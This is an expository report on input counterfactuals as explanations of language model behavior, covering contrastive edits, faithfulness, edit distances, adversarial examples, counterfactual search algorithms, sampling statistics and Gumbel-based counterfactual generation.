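# Input counterfactuals as explanations of language model behavior, and how faithful they are

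## What an input counterfactual says about a model

An input counterfactual explains a language model's behavior by giving an input the model did not receive. It may be an altered prompt that would have changed the behavior, or a new prompt that would have led to the same output. The idea comes from work on automated decisions such as credit scoring, where a counterfactual explanation names a change in the applicant's circumstances that would have reversed the decision. Anyone who can run the model can check such an explanation by running it on the counterfactual input, without access to its inner workings. It is harder to determine what a successful check shows about the reasons for the behavior.

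### What goes into a language model

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation. A person who types into a chatbot sees only part of the model's input. The typed message (the user message) usually comes after a system prompt, a set of instructions from whoever runs the service. According to *System prompts*, a documentation page for Anthropic's Claude models, the Claude apps put a system prompt at the start of every conversation. It supplies recent facts and encourages habits such as discussing topics objectively. Anthropic's updates to this prompt do not apply to programmers who call the model directly, so the same model can receive the same question with different instructions. Each new message is sent along with the earlier turns of the conversation, including the model's own replies. If the model can use tools such as web search, the input also includes descriptions of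 the tools. The programmer Simon Willison has pointed out that Anthropic's published system prompts omit these descriptions.

The same input can give different outputs on different runs, because the software usually samples each next piece of text from probabilities the model assigns. Researchers therefore often use a behavior rate, the share of sampled responses to one prompt that show the behavior.

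Any of this text can help explain why a model gave a particular reply. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted a run of offensive replies on the social network X. The Grok team's statement, quoted in Willison (2025), describes "multiple ablations and experiments", meaning runs with pieces of the instructions removed. The team attributed the replies to three lines. One told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", another to reflect the tone and context of the post, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The instruction about tone also led Grok to follow earlier posts in the same thread, including hate speech. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* adds that the faulty update was live for 16 hours.

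### Input, computation and training

Those three lines were a good answer for an engineer who had to stop the replies, but they did not explain how the model turned such instructions into those particular sentences, or where it had learned to write them. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts existing methods by whether they attribute an output to features of the input, internal components of the model, or the training data.

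A mechanistic explanation attributes a model's output to its internal components. A researcher disturbs a neuron, a layer or a circuit (a connected subnetwork) while the model runs, and measures how the output changes. For training data, the direct test is to retrain the model without one example and compare the results, but repeating this for each example takes too much compute for large models. Methods that need less compute provide weaker causal evidence. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) searches for the training passages most similar to an output, using scores that do not come from the model's own computation. *DataDignity* (2026), which also ranks candidate source documents, warns that a high rank is "not a definitive causal claim" about training or generation.

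Zhang and colleagues stress that the techniques overlap considerably. Experiments that delete a word, a neuron or a training document and observe the output are all counterfactual in the ordinary sense. An input counterfactual changes the input and leaves the trained model as it is. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines an explanation as a claim about behavior that experiments on the prompt can test, and excludes accounts of the internal computation or training data behind that behavior.

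### The refused loan and the blocked web page

The definition has two main sources, both older than today's chatbots. Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, worked on software that keeps advertisements off objectionable web pages. They explain a verdict with a set of words E on the page D. Removing all of these words changes the classifier C's verdict, C(D \ E) ≠ C(D), but removing only some of them does not. In one case the set was *welcome, fiction, erotic, enter, bdsm, adult*. "Welcome" makes sense in this set because adult sites often greet visitors with a notice asking them to confirm their age.

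Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, gave the idea its usual name and a wider form. They were writing about European data protection law and people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and explains that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. The applicant can use this explanation, perhaps to contest the decision, without knowing how the bank's software works. Wachter and colleagues deliberately limit their explanations to describing "a dependency on the external facts", whereas most explanations in machine learning try to convey an algorithm's internal logic.

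In general terms, let x be the actual input, f(x) the model's output and d a measure of distance between inputs. The counterfactual is the nearest input with a different output:

x′ = the input z that minimizes d(x, z), subject to f(z) ≠ f(x)

For the loan, x is the original application and x′ is the same application with the higher income. Wachter and colleagues choose a target output y′, here "loan granted", and search for the x′ that minimizes λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′). The first term penalizes outputs far from y′, and the second penalizes inputs far from x. They raise the weight λ until the output is close enough to y′. Martens and Provost only delete words, which suits web pages but cannot raise an income or add a sentence.

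With only two possible outcomes, any different outcome is the chosen one, but with more than two, the choice of target outcome changes the explanation. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2021) gives the example of a question about where to find a clean pillow case that is not in use, to which the answer is "the drawer". Changing the question so that the pillow case is in use gives "on the bed", while changing "clean" to "dirty" gives "in the laundry hamper". A person who asks why the model gave one answer always has some alternative in mind, and an edit that leads to one alternative does not explain why the model didn't give the other.

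When a model produces open-ended text, f usually has to represent the behavior one wants explained rather than the exact words. If f(x) were a whole paragraph, moving a single comma in it would be enough to make f(x′) ≠ f(x), and running the same prompt twice might be too. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) therefore choose a characteristic of the output, such as toxicity, and use a classifier to detect it. They then look for changes to the prompt that shift how often, or how strongly, the characteristic appears.

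Another common way to explain an output from its input is to give each part of the input an importance score. These scores can disagree with counterfactuals. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) compared counterfactual methods with LIME and SHAP, two widely used scoring methods. The features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient for the prediction.

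### Contrastive edits and reconstructed inputs

Every counterfactual so far has been a contrastive edit, a changed version of the actual input on which the model behaves differently. Language models allow a second kind, and an invented example shows both.

A pet shop runs a chatbot whose system prompt begins "You help customers of a pet shop." A parent asks, "Can I give my 12-year-old half an ibuprofen tablet?" The model replies that ibuprofen is poisonous to dogs and that the customer should call a vet.

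Suppose someone now adds one word, so that the message reads "my 12-year-old son", and the model answers about doses for children. That is a contrastive edit, and it answers the question "what change would have altered this output?" Suppose someone else sets the parent's message aside and works backwards from the reply, looking for a message that would have drawn it out. They arrive at "My old Labrador is limping. Would a little ibuprofen help?", run it, and get the warning about dogs. That is a reconstructed input, and the question it answers is "what input would have produced this output?" The condition on the output has turned round, from f(x′) ≠ f(x) to f(x′) = f(x), and nothing requires x′ to resemble what the parent wrote. (Methods for generating such inputs are a subject of their own.)

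The edit shows the parent how to get a proper answer. The reconstruction shows that the odd reply would be an ordinary one for a dog owner, which suggests that the model treated the child as a dog. This evidence is only suggestive because f(x′) = f(x) is an easy condition to meet. For example, a prompt that tells the model to write a warning about dogs and ibuprofen also meets it, but doesn't explain the reply to the parent.

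Several criteria for judging counterfactuals come from the older literature. *Validity* means that the counterfactual has its claimed effect when someone runs the model on it in a fresh context. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, insist on the fresh context because an earlier answer still in view could sway the new one. *Proximity* is how close the counterfactual is to the actual input under some stated distance. If the distance is the number of words changed, the added "son" is a smaller change than a rewritten system prompt. *Plausibility* is how likely the counterfactual is to occur as a real input. Parents do write "my 12-year-old son", but they would hardly ever write a string of random characters in the same place, even though it might change the reply just as well. *Actionability* is whether the person who gets the explanation could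 make the change. The parent can add a word but has no access to the shop's instructions. *Multiplicity* means that several different counterfactuals are equally valid, as would happen here if deleting the line about the pet shop also produced the advice on children.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness matters more than any of those criteria to someone who wants to know why the model gave its reply. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what determined the behavior. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's "true reasoning process", and distinguishes it from how convincing people find the explanation. Like many papers on language models, it calls the second quality plausibility. This report calls it *persuasiveness*, because plausibility already has a meaning in work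 on counterfactuals.

An explanation can be useful or convincing without being faithful at all. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People who use the highlights would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. In a more realistic example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, which they think may be the worst case. They conclude that human opinion of an explanation should play no part in measuring its faithfulness. Because any explanation simplifies the process it describes and will fail somewhere, they also argue for measuring how faithful it is for particular models, tasks and inputs,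 rather than judging it simply faithful or unfaithful.

Validity is easier to confuse with faithfulness because a valid counterfactual has passed a real test. But the test only compares the outputs for two inputs. It shows that adding "son" changes the reply, not why. One interpretation is that the model mistook the child for a dog because nothing in the original message indicated otherwise. But the word "son" may lead to advice about children regardless of context, or the original message may have been so close to producing a different reply that almost any extra word would have changed it.

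A counterfactual can flip a model's verdict without showing that the replaced word was crucial to the original verdict, and some definitions obscure this. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), the prompt that asks a model for a counterfactual defines it as a minimal edit that changes the words "crucial for classification". One example changes "An animal is running outside", which follows from a sentence about a dog chasing a ball, to "A cat is running outside", which does not. If the model's verdict flips, the new word "cat" had an effect. The flip doesn't show that "animal" was crucial to the first verdict, since the model would presumably have also judged that "something is running outside" follows.

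Wachter and colleagues give two more reasons for caution. First, the algorithms that find counterfactuals are closely related to those that produce adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image too slight for people to notice that still make a classifier mislabel it. Such a change is valid and extremely close to the original, but it explains almost nothing about why the image got its first label. Second, each counterfactual reveals only some of the factors a decision depends on. If the nearest counterfactual for a rejected applicant changes the applicant's race, the decision depended on race. If it changes only the income, the decision may still have depended on race.

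More experiments can narrow the range of interpretations. Karvonen and colleagues investigated a coding mistake by Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. Asked to explain a script, the model misstated the range of a function with parameters named `max` and `min` in 26 of 30 responses. With the parameters renamed `a` and `b`, it made the mistake once in 30. The names `upper` and `lower` also triggered the mistake, while `multiplier` and `offset` suppressed it. This pattern fits the idea that names suggesting a range mislead the model. It fits poorly with another explanation that the first renaming left open, that the model does better with short names. Karvonen and colleagues still do not treat such explanations as ground truth, and expect many to be partly wrong or to miss important causes. They also discard cases where the behavior is unstable, such as a story whose heroine changes from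 Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording.

Experiments on inputs may not be enough to establish how a model reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much work on faithfulness rests on an unstated assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If that is true, enough experiments on inputs would show how a model reasons. But if two models can behave alike for different reasons, an explanation could predict every response and still misdescribe the process behind it. Requiring an explanation to predict responses to related inputs, which researchers call counterfactual simulatability, is therefore stricter than requiring validity but does not guarantee faithfulness.

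A successful input counterfactual proves only that a particular change to the input changes the model's output. Anyone who offers it as an explanation has to say what more is needed for that fact to explain why the model behaved as it did.

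## Deciding which changes to the input count

Before looking for a contrastive edit, one has to decide which parts of the input may change and what may replace them. In the pet shop example, the candidates include single words in the parent's message and whole sentences in the shop's instructions. Goethals and colleagues use words as the units in two of their case studies and sentences in a third. They suggest that a company might use entire documents or policy sections, and that someone investigating bias might allow changes only to pronouns and sensitive attributes.

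How a word is removed or replaced also matters. Deleting "half" from "Can I give my 12-year-old half an ibuprofen tablet?" leaves an ordinary question about a larger dose. Masking the word with underscores shows the model that something is hidden there. Goethals and colleagues mostly use masks, but point out that paraphrases may give more natural counterfactuals.

### Measuring the size of an edit

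Calling one edit smaller than another requires a distance. For free text, the simplest is normalized edit distance. It takes the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn x into z, and divides by the length of the longer text:

d_edit(x, z) = (insertions + deletions + substitutions) / max(|x|, |z|)

Many experiments use prompts built from records with fixed fields, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Hamming distance counts the fields that differ:

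d_H(x, z) = number of fields i for which xᵢ ≠ zᵢ

Gower's distance also takes account of how far a number has moved. It averages a score sᵢ over the p fields:

d_G(x, z) = (s₁ + … + s_p) / p

For a numerical field, sᵢ = |xᵢ − zᵢ| / Rᵢ, where Rᵢ is the range of values the field can take. For a categorical field, sᵢ is 0 if the two values match and 1 if they differ.

Embedding distance is meant to compare meanings. A separate model (an encoder) turns the two texts into lists of numbers, u and v, and the distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

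d_emb(x, z) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

These distances can rank the same edits differently. For example, suppose a prompt for estimating a patient's risk of heart disease contains the sentence "The patient is 60, has a blood pressure of 150 and is a smoker." One edit inserts "not" before "a smoker". Another changes 60 to 58 and 150 to 146. A third rewords the sentence as "This smoker, aged 60, has a blood pressure of 150." Suppose also that ages span 40 years and blood pressures span 80 points. The embedding distances below are made up, because actual distances depend on the encoder.

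| Edit | Edit distance | Hamming | Gower | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert "not" | 1/15 ≈ 0.07 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Change both numbers | 2/14 ≈ 0.14 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Reword the sentence | 7/14 = 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |

Each of the four columns ranks the three edits differently. Inserting "not" is the smallest change by edit distance, although it reverses a medical fact. Hamming and Gower's distances are both zero for the rewording, because the underlying record is the same. That is reasonable if only the medical facts should matter, but a language model may well respond to the wording. An encoder that mostly captures a text's topic could give all three edits a distance near zero.

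Mayne and colleagues chose Gower's distance partly because language models can calculate it reliably from a prompt. They asked the models for the smallest edit, so the models had to be able to apply this definition of distance.

### Two meanings of "minimal"

A minimal counterfactual can mean the nearest one, the input at the smallest distance from x that changes the behavior. Mayne and colleagues use "minimal" this way. Their prompts had only two to four fields with a limited set of values, so they could run each model on every combination (between 1,600 and 1,936 per task), identify the nearest counterfactual, and measure how much farther than necessary a proposed edit went. Free text has too many possible inputs to test them all, so its "nearest" counterfactual is only the nearest one that a search has found.

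Goethals and colleagues call a set of changes "minimal" if it is irreducible, meaning that no smaller part of it would be enough to change the model's output. Martens and Provost defined their sets of words on a web page the same way. This definition requires a list of separate changes but no measure of distance between inputs.

Suppose a refused loan applicant could succeed by earning £15,000 more, or by closing a credit card and repaying a small debt, though neither of the last two steps would be enough alone. Both explanations are irreducible. The higher income is nearer by Hamming distance because it requires one change rather than two. The two-step option could be nearer by Gower's distance if both steps are small relative to the ranges of the features they change.

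Each definition rules out a different fault. Raising the applicant's income to £1 million is irreducible because it is a single change, but it gives little idea of the income the bank requires. The nearest counterfactual would show that. Irreducibility rules out changes that aren't needed to alter the decision. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) describes an alternative loan application that is close to the original but also changes the applicant from female to male. Even if the change of gender has no effect on the decision, the applicant will take it for a cause.

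With Hamming or Gower's distance, the nearest counterfactual is always irreducible, because undoing an unnecessary change would bring it nearer to the original. With embedding distance, undoing one of several changes can move a text farther from the original in meaning, so the nearest counterfactual may include a change that isn't needed to produce the new behavior.

### Text that a model rarely meets

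Deleting or masking words is easy, but it often produces text unlike anything people write. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unusual the results were for two versions of Gemma-2b, a small model from Google. They altered sentences from film reviews and counted how many the model rated less probable than 99 percent of the original sentences. For the version trained to follow instructions, between 20 and 81 percent of the sentences fell below that threshold after deletion, depending on which words they removed. After masking, at least 93 percent did. When a second language model, trained for the purpose, filled the gaps with new words, the figure was between 1 and 11 percent. For the version fine-tuned on the review task, no method exceeded 3 percent, so whether an altered sentence is unusual can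 depend on the model.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) explain why strange text is a problem in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They imagine training BERT, an older language model often used for classification, to classify single words as positive or negative. If a researcher masks the word, the model receives only the mask symbol and gives the same output every time. No training example contained that symbol, so the output depends largely on design choices and the random numbers that the model started with, but people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data.

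A model can also sometimes infer a masked word from the rest of the sentence. In "the film did ___ work", the missing word is almost certainly "not". *RORA* (2024) reports that models in pilot experiments could exploit such grammatical clues.

More natural replacements do not always help. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) examined a method that scores a word's importance by having BERT substitute likely alternatives. Across six metrics and three datasets, it found no evidence that this was better than deleting the word. Highly predictable words always scored near zero, however much they mattered to the classifier, presumably because BERT tended to put the same word back. But natural replacements did consistently improve the scoring method LIME on several metrics. These results concern importance scores, but contrastive edits face the same difficulty, because a method that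 proposes only likely words will seldom replace a word that the context makes almost inevitable.

Fluent text can still be implausible if its facts don't fit together, which happens easily in medicine. Changing a premenopausal patient's age from 52 to 75 produces a grammatical description of someone who is very unlikely to exist. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) tested six language models on exam questions after adding an opening sentence that gave a patient's race and sex. If a question did not already open with a patient's age, their software gave the age as 45, even when the patient was a newborn. In one case, it added a sentence about a 45-year-old man to a question about a study's statistics.

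One remedy is to have experts check the edits. For *MedEinst* (2026), a set of 5,383 pairs of clinical cases, four physicians reviewed a sample of 1,500 pairs. They answered yes-or-no questions on criteria such as clinical plausibility, logical consistency and whether the edit was minimal, and 96.1 percent of the sampled pairs met the standard. Another remedy is to compare real records instead of editing them. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) chose pairs of records from existing datasets that differed in at most two fields. They report that an earlier method, which generated its edits, produced medically inconsistent patients when they applied it to breast cancer records.

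### Adversarial examples

Searching for the smallest effective change can lead to an adversarial example, such as an image with one of the imperceptible perturbations described earlier. Wachter and colleagues, quoted in Browne and Swift's *Semantics and explanation* (2020), called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but they saw two differences. Work on adversarial examples used unsuitable distance measures, which favored tiny changes to many pixels over a larger change to a few. The resulting images also fell outside the space of real images, so they did not describe a possible world.

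Browne and Swift reject both points. Other researchers had fooled image classifiers by changing a single pixel, which is the sparsest possible edit but explains nothing. Adversarial images can also exist in the real world, since they keep working after someone prints them and photographs the prints. Browne and Swift conclude that searching for a counterfactual explanation and searching for an adversarial example are formally equivalent, since both look for the nearest x′ with a chosen different output. They think the results differ in what the inputs mean to people. "Your income was too low" is an explanation because income is meaningful to people and bears on a loan, while the redness of one pixel has no such meaning. A counterfactual for an image would become explanatory, they argue, if it could refer to meaningful features inside the network, such as a neuron that responds to hubcaps.

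Freiesleben objects that counterfactuals and adversarial examples cannot be the same thing, because an adversarial example has to be misclassified and a counterfactual does not. A classifier that labels every image correctly would therefore have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, such as a handwritten 9 that closely resembles a given 3. A lesser difference, Freiesleben adds, is that a counterfactual should be as close to the original as possible, while an adversarial example can be slightly farther away. Adversarial examples can also occur when the inputs are meaningful. For example, an applicant might get a loan by claiming to own two more pets than they do.

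The perfect classifier shows that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are different concepts, but it does not undermine Browne and Swift's point that one search can return either. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for generating the two are equivalent, and derives limits on how far apart their solutions can be.

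Misclassification is also a poor guide to whether an edit explains anything. Suppose adding a string of random characters to the parent's question makes the chatbot give correct advice about children. The model has made no mistake on the new input, so the edit is not adversarial by Freiesleben's definition, but it is as baffling as an adversarial image. Browne and Swift's account fits this case better, because the characters mean nothing to the parent. Misclassification is also hard to define for open-ended replies, because they often have no single correct output.

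### When a truthful edit is hard to read

An edit that makes no sense to people may still show accurately what a model relies on. According to one theory that Freiesleben summarizes, adversarial examples exploit patterns that help predict the right label but that people do not use. If so, a rule that admits only plausible edits would hide some of the patterns a classifier relies on. Hase and colleagues likewise accept that when replacing a word changes a trained model's output, the replacement caused the change, but they are concerned about what people will conclude from this about the model's behavior on ordinary text.

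Plausible edits have the opposite weakness, because they often change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell which change mattered. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh masked more and more words in a film review, and had a model fill the gaps with fluent text, until the fine-tuned Gemma's classification of the review flipped or half the words were masked. Even with the best method of choosing words, they had to mask about a third of the sentence on average.

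An edit is confounded if it changes both the thing that the explanation names and something else that could have produced the effect. Adding "son" to the parent's message makes it clear that the 12-year-old is human, but it also specifies the child's sex. Writing "my 12-year-old child" makes it clear that the child is human without specifying the sex. Purkayastha and colleagues added a sentence before exam questions, and the models changed their answers in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons with the original question. This result is harder to interpret because the added sentence gave a race and a sex, sometimes mentioned an age, and could contradict the case that followed. They therefore call the experiment a stress test rather than "a clean causal intervention".

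When an edit changes several things at once, the usual way to separate their effects is to make each change on its own, but this can reintroduce implausible inputs. For example, if a real record differs from the original in age, menopausal status and the model's prediction, finding out which of the two fields was responsible would require running the model on a 75-year-old premenopausal patient. The model's prediction for her may have little to do with its predictions for real patients. An explanation that names both fields together is less precise but relies only on realistic inputs.

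People seem to prefer larger edits that make sense. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked 42 computer science students to alter handwritten digits that a classifier had mislabeled, so that it would classify them correctly. The students made significantly larger changes than three of the four algorithms tested. The fourth, which redraws the image with a generative model, made changes of similar or greater size. Half of the students were told to make the smallest changes possible, and their edits were smaller than the other students' but still larger than those of the three algorithms. In a pilot with five people and a different set of drawings, participants corrected a helicopter misclassified as a mushroom by adding rotor blades, while the algorithms altered a few pixels almost imperceptibly.

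The students' digits were also better examples of the correct number. The classifier's average confidence in the new label was 0.94 for their versions and at most 0.66 for the algorithms'. Part of this gap may exist because Delaney and colleagues averaged all the students' versions of each digit before making the comparison, which could smooth away individual oddities. The task may also have contributed, since someone who wants to help a program recognize a 5 has good reason to draw a clear 5. The result shows what a 5 looks like more than where the classifier's boundary lies. These findings don't establish whether people would edit prompts in the same way.

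### Training models to have plausible counterfactuals

If the nearest counterfactuals of a model are implausible, one can search for better ones or change the model. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, take the second route. During training, their method repeatedly picks an input and a different target label, and adjusts the input step by step until the model assigns it that label. It then compares this counterfactual x′ with a real training example x⁺ that has the target label. If s is the score the model gives an input for that label, training minimizes

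classification loss + λ₁ [s(x′) − s(x⁺)] + λ₂ (adversarial loss) + λ₃ (stabilizing penalty)

The second term lowers the score of the artificial input and raises that of the real one, so that realistic changes are the only easy way to reach the target label. The adversarial loss trains the model to keep its original label for inputs from early in the search, when the changes are still tiny. The weights λ balance the terms.

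Altmeyer and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets: four artificial ones, four tables of real data such as credit records, and one set of handwritten digits. Across the datasets, the average distance between counterfactuals and real examples of the target class fell by about 16 percent, with results ranging from a 59 percent reduction to no significant change. The models also became much more resistant to adversarial attacks. But the search for a valid counterfactual failed more often on some datasets, and on census records its success rate fell from 99 to 68 percent. Altmeyer and colleagues expect this, since the training is designed to remove solutions that are easy to reach but implausible.

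Hase and colleagues had earlier used the name "counterfactual training" for a nearly opposite method. They trained text classifiers on extra copies of each input with most of the words removed, so that such fragments would resemble the training data. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. Their method makes the model's response to an implausible edit more informative, whereas Altmeyer and colleagues try to stop implausible edits from changing the model's prediction.

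Altmeyer and colleagues' method has not been tried on language models, and it may not suit text, because it searches by making small numerical adjustments and words cannot change gradually. They suspect that it did poorly on the census records for a similar reason, since many of the fields are categories. Retraining also produces a new model, whose counterfactuals do not explain why the old one refused a particular applicant.

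## Finding an edit that changes the behavior

After deciding which changes to allow, someone still has to find one that works, and a single run of a chatbot isn't enough to tell whether an edit does. Suppose the pet shop's model warns about dogs in 70 percent of its replies to the parent. Someone adds "son" to the message, runs it once and gets advice about children. The original message would have produced that advice 30 percent of the time, so the edit may have had no effect.

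When a model samples its replies, an edit can only explain a change in a behavior rate. If r(x) is the probability that a reply to prompt x shows the behavior, an edit that turns x into x′ is valid when

r(x) > τ and r(x′) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the person asking for the explanation has to choose. Nobody can observe r(x) itself. In practice one samples n replies, counts the k that show the behavior, and uses k/n as an estimate.

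### Adapting counterfactuals to generated text

Goethals and colleagues name four challenges in moving counterfactual explanations from loan decisions to generated text. First, replies are open-ended, so their method explains a classifier's verdict on the reply. Second, older methods ignore word order, so theirs lets the user choose the units of text to change. Third, the result depends on which combinations of units a search tries and what it puts in their place. Goethals and colleagues leave both choices open, but suggest that trying neighboring words together could save time. Fourth, replies are random, so they run each prompt several times and combine the classifier's verdicts into one score.

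Goethals and colleagues illustrate the problem of randomness with the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". They ran it 100 times through GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and used a classifier to rate each story's sentiment. The average was negative, though some stories were positive. Deleting "horrible" raised the average above zero, so by this measure the word explains the negative sentiment. But GPT-2 still wrote a good number of negative stories without it. If the researchers had instead asked which edit would make very negative stories rare, they would have found a different explanation or none.

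Their first algorithm, PCE-1 (the letters stand for prompt-counterfactual explanation), works like this when the units are words:

1. Run the original prompt several times, ten by default, and compute its score. If the score is not above the threshold, stop, because there is nothing to explain.
2. Mask each word in turn, leaving the others in place, and score each masked prompt in the same way.
3. Rank the words by these scores. Any word whose masking brought the score below the threshold is an explanation by itself.
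4. Combine the remaining words into pairs and then into larger groups, starting with the words that had the lowest scores. Mask and score each group. If a group passes, record it and skip every larger group that contains it, so that the explanations stay irreducible.
5. Stop after five explanations or 60 seconds.

In one case study, Goethals and colleagues had two small open models, Llama 3.1-8B and OLMo-2-1B, continue news headlines into full stories, and used a classifier to label each story left, center or right. They looked for the causes of right-leaning stories, a choice they describe as arbitrary. The headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation" produced right-leaning stories in 8 of 10 runs with both models. An edit counted as an explanation if it reduced that count below 5. For Llama, masking "RFK" reduced the count to 3, and so did masking "after"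 and "accusation" together. For OLMo, masking "Trump", "Democrat" or "accusation" reduced it to 0, and masking "challenges" or "to" reduced it to 1.

The underscores themselves may explain why masking "to" changed OLMo's stories. A small model given a headline with a gap may write something other than an ordinary news story, whichever word is missing. The word "to" is unlikely to have made the stories lean right, and chance is a poor explanation because five different maskings all had about the same large effect. Rewording the headline would be a better test, since it leaves no gap.

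Goethals and colleagues did try rewording, on new headlines. They took the 20 words that appeared most often in the explanations relative to how common they were, and picked the 100 new headlines that contained the most of them. OLMo's stories leaned right 49.8 percent of the time, compared with 38.3 percent for random headlines. Subject matter could account for this difference, because headlines with words like "Netanyahu" tend to be about certain topics. When they substituted synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister", the share of right-leaning stories fell to 31.4 percent. This is better evidence that the wording matters, but they did not test synonyms for other words in the same headlines.

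A separate case study on story prompts did include such a comparison. Paraphrasing the sentences that PCE-1 identified lowered OLMo's average negative-sentiment score from 0.39 to 0.28, but paraphrasing randomly chosen sentences lowered it almost as much, to 0.31. In nearly a third of cases the random sentence was also part of an explanation, so the comparison somewhat understates the advantage of paraphrasing the identified sentences. Even so, much of the improvement may have come from paraphrasing itself, regardless of which sentences were chosen.

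PCE-1 finds no edit if the model behaves the same way whatever the prompt contains. Goethals and colleagues consider this informative because it suggests that the behavior comes from the model rather than the wording of the prompt.

### Causes that come from chance

An estimate from ten or thirty replies can be far from the true rate. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates. With p = k/n and z = 1.96, the 95 percent interval is

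[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Karvonen and colleagues counted Gemma's coding mistake in 26 of 30 replies before renaming the parameters and in 1 of 30 afterwards. The intervals for these counts are about 70 to 95 percent and 1 to 17 percent, so far apart that the renaming clearly had an effect. The evidence for Llama's headline is weaker. A count of 8 in 10 gives an interval of 49 to 94 percent, which overlaps with the interval of 11 to 60 percent for a count of 3 in 10.

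These intervals assume that someone chose an edit in advance and tested it once. A search tests many edits and reports the ones that passed, and some will pass by luck. Suppose the true behavior rate is 60 percent, and an edit passes when fewer than half of ten sampled replies show the behavior. An edit that has no effect still has a 17 percent chance of passing. If a prompt has twelve words and masking any one of them has no effect, the chance that at least one edit passes is 1 − (1 − 0.166)¹², or 89 percent. On average, two of the twelve words will look like causes.

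| Replies per edit | Chance that one irrelevant edit passes | Chance that at least one of twelve passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 89% |
| 30 | 10% | 71% |
| 100 | 2% | 18% |

A small sample can also make us miss a real cause. An edit that lowers the true rate of the behavior from 60 to 40 percent fails the ten-reply test 37 percent of the time.

Larger samples help less when the original rate is close to the threshold. In a study of toxic replies, Goethals and colleagues sampled 100 replies per prompt and required an edit to bring the number of toxic replies below 5. Before any edit, OLMo gave 6 toxic replies to a prompt that quoted a call to fly the Confederate flag. If the true rate for that prompt is 6 percent, an edit that doesn't change it still passes 28 percent of the time.

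Retesting on fresh samples solves this problem. One can search with ten replies per edit, then draw 100 new replies for each edit that passes. In the twelve-word example, the chance that any irrelevant edit passes both rounds is about 3 percent. The second round needs about 200 replies on average, while giving every edit 100 replies from the start would take 1,200. The new replies must replace the old ones rather than add to them, because the old ones are partly why the edit passed. The same applies to the original prompt if someone picked it from a large collection for its high rate. PCE-1 doesn't retest, and accepts single words based on the same replies it used to rank them.

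### Holding the randomness fixed

Resampling shows how often an edited prompt produces the behavior, but not what the edit would have done to one particular reply. A second run differs from the first in its random choices as well as its prompt. Some researchers therefore keep the random choices fixed and change only the prompt.

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token v (a word or part of a word) a score ℓᵥ. The Gumbel-max trick samples from these scores by adding a separate random number gᵥ, drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, to each score:

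next token = the v that maximizes ℓᵥ + gᵥ

Each token wins with the same probability as in ordinary sampling, but all the randomness is now in the numbers gᵥ, which one can save and reuse.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that gives its favorite color as blue, the color of the sea. "Blue" is then changed to "purple" in the reply, and the model continues from there. With new random numbers, it thanks the user for asking. If it reuses the random numbers from the original reply, it adds that purple is the color of lavender, which follows the pattern of the original sentence.

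If nobody saved the random numbers used in sampling, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, show how to draw new ones that would produce the same text. At each position, they draw a number for the actual token that is large enough for it to be chosen, and smaller numbers for all the other tokens so that none of them is chosen instead. They used this method to study changes to a model rather than to its prompt. In one experiment, they edited GPT2-XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. A sentence in which someone established the museum in Paris in 1308 became one in which Pope Hadrian established it in Rome in 1108. They conclude that the edit had side effects beyond the location, which would be harder to notice in two unrelated samples.

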